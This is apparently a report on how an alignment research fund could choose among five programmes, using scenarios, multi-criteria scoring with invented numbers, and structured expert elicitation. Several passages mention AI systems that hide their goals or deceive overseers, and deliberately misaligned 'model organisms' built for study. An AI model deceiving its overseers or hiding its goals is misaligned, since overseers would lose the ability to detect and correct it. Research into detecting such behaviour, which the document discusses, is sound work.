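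*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many observers moved to shorter timelines after METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But faster progress does not mean that dangerous systems already exist, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The evidence is a good reason to give the "soon" future more weight, but a fund that dropped the late future altogether would be relying on an extrapolation.

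### Whether developers will accept the cost

Some programmes require much bigger changes from developers than others. Monitoring a model with a probe is cheap, while adopting a new architecture might mean abandoning a system that cost billions to build. Research that requires such large changes is useful only if a developer is willing to make them.

Companies' statements about safety are weak evidence of what they will give up for it. Chan and Huamani report that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. At the time, METR was partway through the study that found Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled. The study was also meant to cover how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

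### Why a few familiar stories mislead

Scenario planners often choose the two uncertainties with the highest impact and unpredictability, and combine their extremes into four stories. A funder who chose timeline and difficulty would lose sight of the other axes. Ram (2012) also warns, in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, that a plausible story can give people misplaced confidence that it will happen, and that people tend to reject futures that differ from what they expect.

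Mowshowitz points out that METR's estimate puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a familiar and detailed scenario in which AI research speeds itself up. METR measured only the pace of progress, so its estimate does not by itself support the rest of the scenario, including the parts about companies and governments.

In *Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA*, Ram, Montibeller and Morton (2011) propose a quick way to build a larger and more varied set of scenarios. The analyst gives each uncertainty several possible values and combines them systematically, with a focus on extreme outcomes. Each scenario is a snapshot of one moment, without a long account of how the world got there. The analyst works backwards from the objectives, asking how each uncertainty could help or harm them, and then compares the options by regret. Ram and colleagues tried the method on food security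 in Trinidad and Tobago.

One snapshot for alignment might read: "In 2029, AI systems do most of the research at two companies. The newest systems work on unfamiliar principles, and people can't follow their reasoning." An expert can score the five programmes against this snapshot without having to believe a story about how it happened. It is one of the "soon and unlike today's" combinations that the consistency check removed, but it looks less absurd now that AI does so much of the research. The fund could keep the snapshot to stress-test its preferred portfolio.

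The evidence for the method is limited. Ram tested it in a thesis with case studies, a simulation and an experiment, and found that it made elicitation more efficient and the chosen options more robust. But the assessments of its practical impact covered only one decision maker at a time. Ram also designed it for large commitments that are hard to reverse, such as selling a port, whereas a funder can stop a research programme more easily.

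### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. A precise scenario will almost certainly not come true in every detail, and a probability can make a guess look like knowledge. These planners instead look for options that do acceptably well in every scenario.

A funder who leaves out probabilities still gives the scenarios weights. If there are two "soon" scenarios and one "late" one and the funder averages the results, "soon" gets two-thirds of the weight. Splitting the late scenario in two would reduce that to half, although nothing about the world has changed. Decision rules based only on the worst case have a similar problem, because one far-fetched scenario can determine the choice.

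A reasonable compromise is to assign probabilities to broad groups of futures, such as all those in which powerful systems come late and alignment is hard, and to let each scenario represent its group. If experts disagree, the analyst can keep their beliefs separate, as Baker and colleagues do.

### Whether to concentrate on short timelines

A funder might also favour the futures in which its work matters most, whatever their probability. People use this argument to support work aimed at short timelines. If powerful systems come soon, few others will have had time to prepare, so each contribution counts for more, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. This work can also be useful later because, as Forethought notes, it builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if powerful systems take longer.

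Forethought compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and finds strong arguments against prioritizing short timelines. Longer timelines give resources more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by about 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by about two to six. People would also understand the problem better by then, and some slow work will be ready only if it starts now.

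Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably matter most if powerful systems are two to ten years away. It argues that people who can do the work themselves should lean towards the short end of that range and funders towards the long end, partly because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. That spending limit applies less to a fund with 60 million dollars and five programmes ready to start. Forethought also describes its note as rough, and published it ten months before METR's assessment.

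#### Counting leverage twice

Leverage, meaning how much difference a funder's work can make if a given future arrives, is easy to count twice. The fund's scores already include it, because they measure how far a programme reduces the probability of catastrophe. If a programme is more valuable under short timelines because few others are working on them, its score for that future should be higher. Giving that future extra weight for the same reason counts the effect again.

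Suppose "soon" has a probability of 30 percent and "late" 70 percent, and the fund is comparing two hypothetical programmes. The last column shows the result if the fund also triples the weight on "soon", because work matters more in that scenario, and then rescales the weights to add up to one.

| | Score if soon | Score if late | Expected score | With extra weight on "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
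| Quick programme | 30 | 10 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Slow programme | 15 | 20 | 18.5 | 17.2 |

The slow programme is the better choice, but the extra weight makes the quick one look better. In general, let $p_s$ be the probability of future $s$, $L_s$ the leverage available in it, and $r_s$ how well a programme suits it. The score is $L_s r_s$, so the expected score is

$$\sum_s p_s L_s r_s$$

If the scores already include leverage, multiplying the probabilities by leverage too counts it twice, replacing $L_s$ with $L_s^2$. Weighting the probabilities by leverage is right only if the scores leave it out, as they would if experts rated each programme from 0 to 10 for how well it suits each future.

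Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. The fund's scores don't include this consideration, so a funder who accepts the estimate could multiply the later future's scores by 1.3 to 1.5 without double-counting.

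### When research changes the future

Scenario planners assume that their own choices don't affect which scenario arrives. That assumption can be wrong for alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was partly safety research, but it also made models more valuable as products. Anthropic has argued that RLHF counted as safety research because later safety methods built on it. The company also said it must avoid safety-motivated work that speeds up the deployment of dangerous systems. A critic commenting on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding up the AI race by competing with each other.

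A funder can roughly estimate the size of this effect. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if powerful systems come soon and 30 percent if they come late. A new training method that makes "soon" one percentage point more likely then adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk. This equals one point on the fund's scale, which the funder should subtract from the programme's score. The method also does harm by making slow programmes less likely to finish.

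Convincing evidence that a system is hiding its goals might persuade developers to slow down or governments to step in. Hubinger gives this as one reason to build model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Much of a research programme's value could come from prompting such responses, even if it produced no method for making a system safe.

The simplest approach is to keep the scenarios fixed and record these shifts as a separate adjustment to each programme. In the running example, P is the first candidate for an adjustment, because better post-training methods also improve products.

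### The fund's three scenarios

Of the nine remaining combinations, the fund sets aside the two in which powerful systems arrive late and alignment is easy, because the rest of the field would have years to apply methods that work, and the fund's choice would matter little. For the hard futures, it assumes that developers will make moderate sacrifices for safety but won't give up a competitive product, which leaves four combinations. Finally, it drops the future in which systems arrive late, resemble today's and are hard to align, because it judges that its scores there would fall between those in the other two hard futures.

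That leaves three scenarios. The probabilities of catastrophe are invented, and assume that the fund pays for none of the five programmes.

| Scenario | Powerful systems | Alignment | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: soon and easy | Within a few years, similar to today's | Known methods mostly work | 15% |
| S2: soon and hard | Within a few years, similar to today's | Good behaviour in tests may not last | 40% |
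| S3: late and hard | After a decade or more, on other principles | Good behaviour in tests may not last | 40% |

The risk in S1 is well above zero because developers can still fail to use methods that work, especially when they are in a hurry. The fund rates S3 as risky as S2 because it assumes that the extra time only makes up for the difficulty of unfamiliar systems.

Since one point is a tenth of a percentage point, no portfolio can score more than 150 points in S1 or 400 in S2 and S3. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth 15 points in S1 and 40 in S2 and S3. The scores therefore already reflect the higher stakes of the hard futures, and the fund should not give those futures extra weight for that reason.

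## Scoring each agenda in each future

The fund has five programmes and three scenarios, so it needs fifteen scores. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) usually produces a score by adding up ratings on several criteria. This assumes that a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another, as a good location can make up for a small kitchen when choosing a house. The assumption fails for an alignment agenda, because even a brilliant method reduces no risk if no developer uses it.

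### The standard procedure

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, takes a buyer through a choice among five houses. The steps are roughly these:

1. The buyer states the objective and the kind of choice, here one house out of five.
2. The buyer picks criteria that separate good choices from bad ones: cost, closeness to the city centre, character and size.
3. Each criterion gets a scale with two fixed points. The worst house on that criterion scores 0 and the best scores 100.
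4. The buyer places the other houses in between by strength of preference. If moving from the outer zone to the middle zone would bring 70 percent as much happiness as moving all the way to the centre, the middle zone scores 70.
5. The buyer weights the criteria by comparing swings from worst to best. To do this, the buyer imagines a house that is worst on everything and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one thing at a time. The improvement the buyer would ask for first gets a weight of 1, and the others get fractions of it.
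6. The buyer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, then varies the numbers to see whether the winner changes.

The total is the usual weighted sum, $V(a) = \sum_j w_j v_j(a)$, where $v_j(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight. With Morton's scores and weights, the houses come out like this:

| House | Cost (weight 1.00) | Closeness (0.85) | Character (0.30) | Size (0.50) | Total |
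|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 143.0 |

House 2 wins without being the best on cost, closeness or size.

People often get the weights wrong by asking which criterion is more important. Morton calls such questions meaningless. Nobody can say whether money matters more than lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The UK government gives its analysts a similar warning in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). Safety matters a lot in a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps the buyer choose. Similarly, if developers were equally likely to adopt the results of all five programmes, adoption would not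 affect the fund's ranking.

A single score can affect the ranking as much as the weights. In a worked example from the UK government's guide, moving some weight to the second criterion puts option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. With a score of 40, C's total would have been 75 and A would have stayed ahead.

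A scale also needs a clear meaning at each level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates AI companies' written safety policies, gives a company 0 percent on a criterion if its policy doesn't mention the topic, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, and 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps. These descriptions help two raters reach the same score, but they don't make the steps equal, since going from 25 to 50 percent could reduce risk by much more or less than going from 50 to 75. The fund can avoid this problem by using probabilities, because a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is the same size as a rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

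### When scores can be added

The additive formula requires preferential independence, which means that the buyer can judge an improvement on one criterion without knowing how the house performs on the others. In Morton's example of a failure, a buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby. The pool matters much less if there is already a park, so adding points for both overstates the value of a house near both. The buyer can fix this by replacing both criteria with one, places to exercise. An analyst can often spot the problem in a workshop, when an expert who is asked for a score says that it depends on something else.

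Criteria also must not overlap. If a funder scored agendas on both "usefulness under short timelines" and "speed of results", they would count the same quality twice for an agenda that produces results quickly.

A funder who can choose several options must also give doing nothing a score of zero. Suppose programmes A, B and C would cut risk by 20, 30 and 40 points, and C costs as much as A and B together. A and B are the better purchase because together they cut risk by 50 points, compared with 40 for C. But if the funder sets the worst programme at 0 and the best at 100, as the house buyer did, the scores become 0, 50 and 100, and A and B together seem only half as valuable as C. When doing nothing scores zero, a programme that makes things worse gets a negative score.

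### Criteria that have to be multiplied

Suppose a funder rates an agenda 90 out of 100 on its chance of success, 0 on its chance of adoption and 90 on its benefit if adopted, for an average of 60. A second agenda rated 50 on all three averages 50 and ranks lower, although only the second could do any good. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because as long as success or benefit has any weight, the first agenda gets credit for a result that nobody will use.

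The ratings fail the independence test because a larger benefit matters only if somebody adopts the method. Multiplying them gives the right answer. The first agenda scores 0.9 × 0 × 0.9 = 0, and the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Health economists had the same problem. They measure many treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply years of life by a factor for their quality. Morton explains that adding the two instead would give credit for excellent health that lasts no time at all.

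Some criteria should still be added together rather than multiplied. A monitoring tool might catch a deceptive model and also give regulators evidence that models deceive. Each benefit is worth something without the other, so the funder can score them separately and add the scores. To decide whether to add or multiply a criterion, the funder can set it to zero. If that makes the option worthless, the criterion should multiply the others.

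### Working out one score

The fund's objective is to lower the probability of catastrophe, and a grant can do that only through a chain of events. Researchers must get a result in time, developers must adopt it, and it must reduce the risk. Let $p$ be the chance of a result in time, $q$ the chance of adoption given such a result, and $b$ the cut in risk if developers adopt it, in percentage points. One point is a tenth of a percentage point, so the score is

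$$s = 10 \times p \times q \times b$$

Take programme I, interpretability-based monitoring, in S2, where powerful systems come soon and are hard to align. The fund gives it a 0.7 chance of a result in time and a 0.5 chance of adoption. If developers adopt the result, the risk falls by 10 percentage points, from 40 to 30 percent. The expected cut is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

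which is a score of 35. Here the 0.7 refers only to a result that would not exist in time without the grant.

The fund also has to specify whose adoption counts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that protection against misuse works only if every leading developer adopts it, because otherwise an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Adoption by a single company may be enough to address a fault in that company's own model.

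The chance of adoption must be conditional on a result in time, because the same circumstances can affect both. Suppose that S2 covers two equally likely versions of the future. In one, companies cooperate with researchers, the chance of a result is 0.9 and the chance of adoption is 0.8. In the other, they keep researchers out, and the chances are 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, as before, and multiplying them gives 0.35. But the true chance that both happen is

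$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2}{2} = 0.41$$

The score should then be 41 instead of 35. If the two chances moved in opposite directions, it would be 29. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* identifies this error in similar formulas for comparing causes, and finds no general upper limit on its size. Asking for the chance of adoption *given* a result in time avoids the error. In this example, that chance would be about 0.59, and 0.7 × 0.59 is 0.41.

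### Three ways to use MCDA with scenarios

Paul Goodwin and George Wright proposed the simplest way to combine MCDA with scenarios. As Stewart and colleagues describe it, the analyst builds one additive model with one set of weights, uses it to score every option in every scenario, and shows the decision maker the resulting table. The decision maker then chooses, presumably looking for an option that does reasonably well in every scenario.

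Using a single set of weights across all futures can be a problem because priorities may differ between them. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a government that cares about both economic equality and conservation. In a boom it can persuade voters to accept costly conservation, but in a recession it may weigh the two goals quite differently.

Goodwin and Wright had illustrated their approach only with hypothetical problems. Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei tried it on two real strategic decisions in *Combining scenario planning and multi-criteria decision analysis in practice* (2006). They had difficulty assessing every option in every scenario on the same basis, so they proposed a separate model for each scenario, with its own weights. They then looked for options that were robust across the scenarios, without combining the results into one total. Two cases can show that a difficulty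 exists, but not how common it is or whether the revised method leads to better choices. Ram wrote in 2012 that nobody had systematically assessed how such approaches affect the quality of decisions.

Stewart and colleagues found another weakness, which separate weights may not fix. Suppose two policies affect two groups of people, and each group ends up either well off or badly off. The table shows who ends up well off. Its labels are invented, but the pattern comes from their work.

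| | Recession | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Neither group | Both groups |
| Policy B | Group 1 only | Group 2 only |

With equal weights, policy A scores 0 in the recession and 1 in the boom, while policy B scores 0.5 in both. A government that wants to treat the groups equally could reasonably prefer A, even though B looks safer. Adding the two groups together hides the reason.

Stewart and colleagues therefore treat each pair of a criterion and a scenario as a criterion of its own, which they call a metacriterion. Each pair $(j, r)$ of criterion and scenario gets its own scores and its own weight:

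$$V(a) = \sum_j \sum_r w_{jr} v_{jr}(a)$$

In the example, group 2 fares the same under both policies, so the choice depends only on whether it matters more to help group 1 in the recession, when group 2 is badly off, or in the boom, when group 2 is well off. That is a value judgment the government now has to make openly.

The drawback is the number of weights. Stewart and colleagues suggest using four to six scenarios and guess that people can't handle more than about 30 to 50 criterion-scenario pairs. They recommend comparing swings in stages, for example across scenarios for each criterion and then across criteria in one scenario. Their example, a farming policy with three criteria and four scenarios, has twelve pairs. Genetically modified crops win with 57.5 points, against 51.4 for the current crops and 47.2 for hardier ones. The modified crops are the most expensive choice in all four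 scenarios, but food production supplies 56.7 of their points, so a critic would know to challenge the weights on food production.

The weights can also reflect beliefs about how likely each scenario is. A farmer who doubts that the rains will fail may give the dry scenarios low weights, and multiplying those weights by a low probability later would count the same doubt twice.

The fund needs only Goodwin and Wright's table, because the fund has one objective and a percentage point of risk means the same in every scenario. If it also wanted to prevent an extreme concentration of power, it would have two objectives in each of three scenarios, and using six metacriteria would be worth the effort.

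### How people have scored alignment work

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared complete plans for building a safe system with the machine learning methods of the time. There were four criteria:

- **Outer alignment:** would people be happy with a model that really pursued the goal developers trained it on?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce a model that really pursues that goal?
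- **Training competitiveness:** could a team that is ahead afford this way of training without losing its lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

Hubinger considered all four criteria necessary, so a funder who turned them into numbers should multiply them. Otherwise a plan to do nothing could score well overall because it is safe, even though, as Hubinger points out, it doesn't help. Hubinger discusses each plan in words rather than scores, which makes sense for plans with so many unknown parts.

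The criteria can overlap. In one plan, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the answers, and overseers regularly inspect it for deception. Weak inspection tools could lower the plan's rating on inner alignment, because overseers may miss a deceptive model, and on training competitiveness, because training may stall if models are too opaque to pass inspection. Rating the two separately could therefore penalise the plan twice for poor tools. A funder can avoid this by rating training competitiveness on the assumption that the inspections work.

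Hubinger's criteria can't be used for the fund's whole list. By design, they exclude fundamentally different ways of building AI, which programme N works on. They also don't cover whether a plan would be ready in time.

#### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders in effective altruism use a formula that Coefficient Giving first developed. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, its three factors are scale (the good done by solving the whole problem), solvability (the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now). Multiplied together, they give the good done per extra dollar:

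$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{relative increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{relative increase in effort}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scales, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding points is then the same as multiplying the factors. A problem that gets 10 million dollars a year scores 8 for neglectedness and one that gets 100 million scores 6. (Zero has no logarithm, so a funder using this method should first remove any agenda that nobody would adopt.)

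With these definitions, nothing counts twice, but people who use the formula informally can count neglectedness twice, as 80,000 Hours itself warns. Suppose two agendas are equally valuable, and doubling the effort would solve a tenth of either problem. Others spend $10 million on one and $100 million on the other. Per extra dollar, the neglected agenda is about ten times better. But if an expert judges tractability by how much of each problem an extra $10 million would solve, the estimates are about 10 percent and 1 percent, which already account for neglectedness. Multiplying by neglectedness again makes the neglected agenda look a hundred times better.

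How a funder divides the field into agendas also affects the scores. A carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than the broad one that contains it, so "probes for deception" could outscore "interpretability" even if the funder would support the same researchers either way.

#### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability and left out neglectedness. That was right for their definitions, because their tractability question asked what an *additional* 10 million dollars would achieve. A funder who multiplied their results by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice.

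The survey leaves out the chance of adoption, because experts rated each area's importance assuming that its main problems had been solved and the solutions put into use. For programme I in S2, that would be like setting the chance of adoption to 1 instead of 0.5, which doubles the score to 70. The omission favours methods that developers would be reluctant to adopt.

Experts rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area would "significantly" reduce the risk of severe harm, so an area that would remove a fifth of the risk and one that would remove nearly all of it could both get a 5. Some averages also depend on very few people. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got 5.00 for importance from three experts and 4.25 for tractability from four. If one of the three had given it a 4, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have come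 third.

Theoretical topics such as the study of how training finds its solutions ranked near the bottom. The two-year horizon probably explains some of this, and experts' timelines may explain more. A single score per area combines an expert's view of the research with their view of the future. Two experts could agree on how useful theory is in each scenario and still rate it very differently because one expects powerful systems soon and the other expects them late. Scoring each area separately for each scenario shows whether they disagree about the research itself.

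### The fund's scores

These are the fund's fifteen scores. They are all invented, and a real fund would have to get them from experts.

| Programme | S1: soon and easy | S2: soon and hard | S3: late and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: post-training methods | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| I: interpretability-based monitoring | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| O: scalable oversight | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| T: theory with guarantees | 5 | 15 | 45 |
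| N: new architectures | 0 | 5 | 20 |

P does best in scenarios where known methods mostly work, and loses most of its value where good behaviour in tests may not last. Its score of 50 points in S1 represents a 5-percentage-point cut in risk, a third of the total risk in that scenario. The fund should question this score first, because companies might do the same work anyway. The score also excludes the separate adjustment for bringing powerful systems sooner.

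I and O have similar scores in all three futures. Their scores in S3 assume that researchers can adapt today's monitoring and oversight methods to systems that work on other principles, and have ten years or more to do it.

T's score depends mainly on time. In S2, the fund gives it a 0.2 chance of a result in time, a 0.5 chance of adoption and a cut of 15 percentage points if adopted, for a score of 15. In S3, the chance of a result in time rises to 0.6 and the other two numbers stay the same, so the score triples to 45. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind takes an "anytime" approach but also considers formal methods and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) worth funding as slower bets.

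N needs even more time, because developers would have to replace their existing systems. In S1, N is worth nothing to the fund, since developers already have methods that mostly work and no time to start again.

The fund should not rescale each column from 0 to 100, as the house buyer did with each criterion. A 10-point gap would become 20 points in S1, where the scores run from 0 to 50, but 33 points in S2, where they run from 5 to 35. The same reduction in risk would then count for more in S2 only because the programmes' scores are closer together there.

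The fund should also not drop O just because I matches or beats it in every scenario. The fund can buy three programmes, and O may well be the second or third best. Somebody buying only one house, by contrast, can rule out House 5, because House 2 is at least as good on every criterion and has more character.

For now, the fund adds the scores of the programmes it pays for. P, I and O together score 105 in S1, which would cut the risk there from 15 percent to 4.5 percent. That is a very large effect for 60 million dollars, and the sum will be too high if two of the programmes would prevent the same disasters.

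## Getting usable judgements from experts

The fund made up its fifteen scores. A real fund would have to ask people who know the work. Each score combines the chance of a result in time, the chance of adoption and the cut in risk, so with five programmes and three scenarios, each expert would have to give 45 numbers. People who give such numbers without preparation are usually too confident, and two experts may answer slightly different questions without noticing. Structured elicitation is meant to reduce both problems.

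### Asking for a number

Someone who knew the future could answer a good question without asking what its words mean. "How promising is theory with guarantees?" fails this test. For programme T in S3, the fund could ask: "Suppose powerful systems arrive in 2038 and work on principles unlike today's. What is the probability that by 2036 a leading developer has a training method with a proof of safe behaviour, under assumptions its own engineers accept, that it would not have had without our grant?" Part of the answer can never be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. But experts who disagree will at least be answering the same question.

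Careful wording prevents more disagreement than one might expect. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recorded pairs of AI safety researchers talking through research proposals that they had scored differently. In 28 percent of 129 disagreements, the main cause was that one of them had misread the proposal, that the text confused them both, or that they were unsure how closely it had to answer the question behind it. (An AI model did the sorting, so the figure is approximate.)

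For quantities such as the reduction in risk, analysts often ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because an expert who starts with a best guess may stay too close to it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of asking health experts and ecologists for a range. In one, the experts gave a range that would contain the true value with a set probability, such as 80 percent. In the other, they gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the range contained the true value. The experts were overconfident by about 28 percentage points with the first format and 12 with the second.

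That is good evidence for letting experts state their own confidence, but not for the order of the questions. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) found that people were less overconfident when they wrote down a best guess first. A fund can safely use either order if it asks for all four numbers.

To compare experts who chose different confidence levels, the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert thinks that T's results, if adopted, would cut the risk by 8 to 29 percentage points, with a best guess of 15, and is 70 percent sure of the range. For an 80 percent range, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 80/70:

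$$15 - 7 \times \tfrac{80}{70} = 7 \qquad 15 + 14 \times \tfrac{80}{70} = 31$$

The new range is 7 to 31. It comes from a rule of thumb in the IDEA protocol, a widely used elicitation procedure. The rule assumes that uncertainty grows in proportion to stated confidence.

The fund's formula splits each score into three parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ran experiments with 280 people to test whether splitting estimates makes them more accurate. Splitting helped with very large and very uncertain quantities, but often made other estimates worse. Probabilities like 0.6 and 0.5 are not extreme, so the fund shouldn't expect splitting to make its scores much more accurate.

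Splitting is still worth doing because it shows why experts disagree and whether those who give the same score agree on the reasons. One expert might get T's score of 45 in S3 from a 0.6 chance of a result, a 0.5 chance of adoption and a cut of 15 points. Another might get the same 45 from chances of 0.9 and 0.25 and a cut of 20. The second expert thinks the theorists will probably succeed but developers will probably ignore them. If that's right, some of the 20 million dollars should go to people who work with developers, which the total score alone wouldn't show.

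### Private answers, then discussion

Experts should answer alone first, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone's starting point. They can then discuss their reasons and answer again in private.

*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that discussion helps. At a live event, 5,180 people answered general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered individually and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. These questions had known answers, though, so somebody in a group may have remembered one.

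Alignment research has no such answers, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement with other researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49 percent. But when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for strong confidence before it. Averaging the two discussion partners' original scores gave only 57 percent, so the partners seem to have learned something from each other that averaging missed.

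The 68 percent figure comes from only 58 comparisons, and one researcher supplied 30 of them. For that researcher, agreement rose only from 59 to 62 percent. A fund should ask experts how confident they are, which is easy, but it can't count on an hour of discussion to produce agreement.

A fund should also check whether its experts agree with outsiders, as Baig and colleagues did. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, had four panels of experienced reviewers discuss the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. A fund that held only one workshop would see its experts converge and might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

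### Weighting experts by their record

Some experts are much better than others at judging how much they know. Roger Cooke's classical model uses this to weight each expert's answers. Besides the real questions, experts answer some whose true values the analyst knows but they don't. For each question they give three numbers: one they think has a 5 percent chance of being too high, a median, and one they think has a 5 percent chance of being too low.

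If an expert's ranges are right, 5 percent of the true values should fall below the low number, 45 percent between the low number and the median, 45 percent between the median and the high number, and 5 percent above it. The analyst measures how far the actual shares $s_i$ differ from these expected shares $p_i$:

$$D = \sum_i s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

With $N$ questions, $2ND$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance.

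Two hypothetical experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, the true values fall into the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so $D$ is 0 and the calibration score is 1. For the second, five true values fall into each interval, so half of them lie outside ranges that should have held 90 percent of them. $D$ is then about 0.51, $2ND$ is about 20.4, and the calibration score is roughly 0.0001.

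An expert could get a perfect calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The second expert's ranges may well be narrower, but they are not ten thousand times as informative.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, checked the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the known-answer questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information, because they produced narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so a funder who mainly fears overconfidence has some reason to keep equal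 weights.

### What energy research learned

Energy researchers have asked experts how much public research spending would lower the cost of a technology by 2030, a question very like the fund's. *Expert Views – and Disagreements – About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D* (Anadón, Baker and colleagues, 2016) brought together the elicitations by the three energy teams described earlier, which covered nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, electricity from biomass, and biofuels. For most of the technologies, experts expected research to cut costs by around 20 percent at the budgets considered. Solar power and carbon capture looked promising, but the results for them differed between studies, and the research budgets were also larger. Anadón and colleagues therefore urged caution in deciding which technologies would gain the most from extra money.

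In their introduction to the energy special issue, Baker and colleagues report that changing the questions and collection methods altered the results by about as much as experts differed within a single study. An analysis of five solar studies found lower central cost estimates when interviewers met the experts in person. European experts were more optimistic than American ones, while experts from companies, universities and governments didn't differ significantly. These effects may vary between technologies, so nobody can apply a standard correction. A fund that runs one survey and reports the spread of its answers will probably understate its uncertainty, because different questions could have produced different results.

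In *Decision Frameworks and the Investment in R&D*, Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015) used the three teams' results to choose research portfolios, and suggested that some of their findings might be most useful as a guide to better elicitation. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2018) compared the rates of cost reduction implied by various recent elicitations. They argue that such data make policy analysis more transparent because the uncertainty is explicit. This holds even for inaccurate forecasts, as long as the ranges are wide enough.

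In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six technologies, and forecasts from simple models, with the costs observed in 2019. The models assumed that costs would fall by a steady percentage each year or each time cumulative production doubled. Their ranges contained the observed costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

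A funder should prefer extrapolating a trend to asking for expert opinion where a trend exists. Timelines can be extrapolated from benchmark results, with the problems described earlier. The value of an alignment agenda has no measured trend like the price of solar panels, so the funder has to rely on expert opinion, the weaker method, and should widen the ranges that experts give.

### How well people judge research proposals

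Scientists who review grant applications do a task much like that of the fund's experts. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. Reviewers showed essentially no agreement on the scores or on how they converted an application's strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome of a review depended more on who the reviewer was than on the research proposed.

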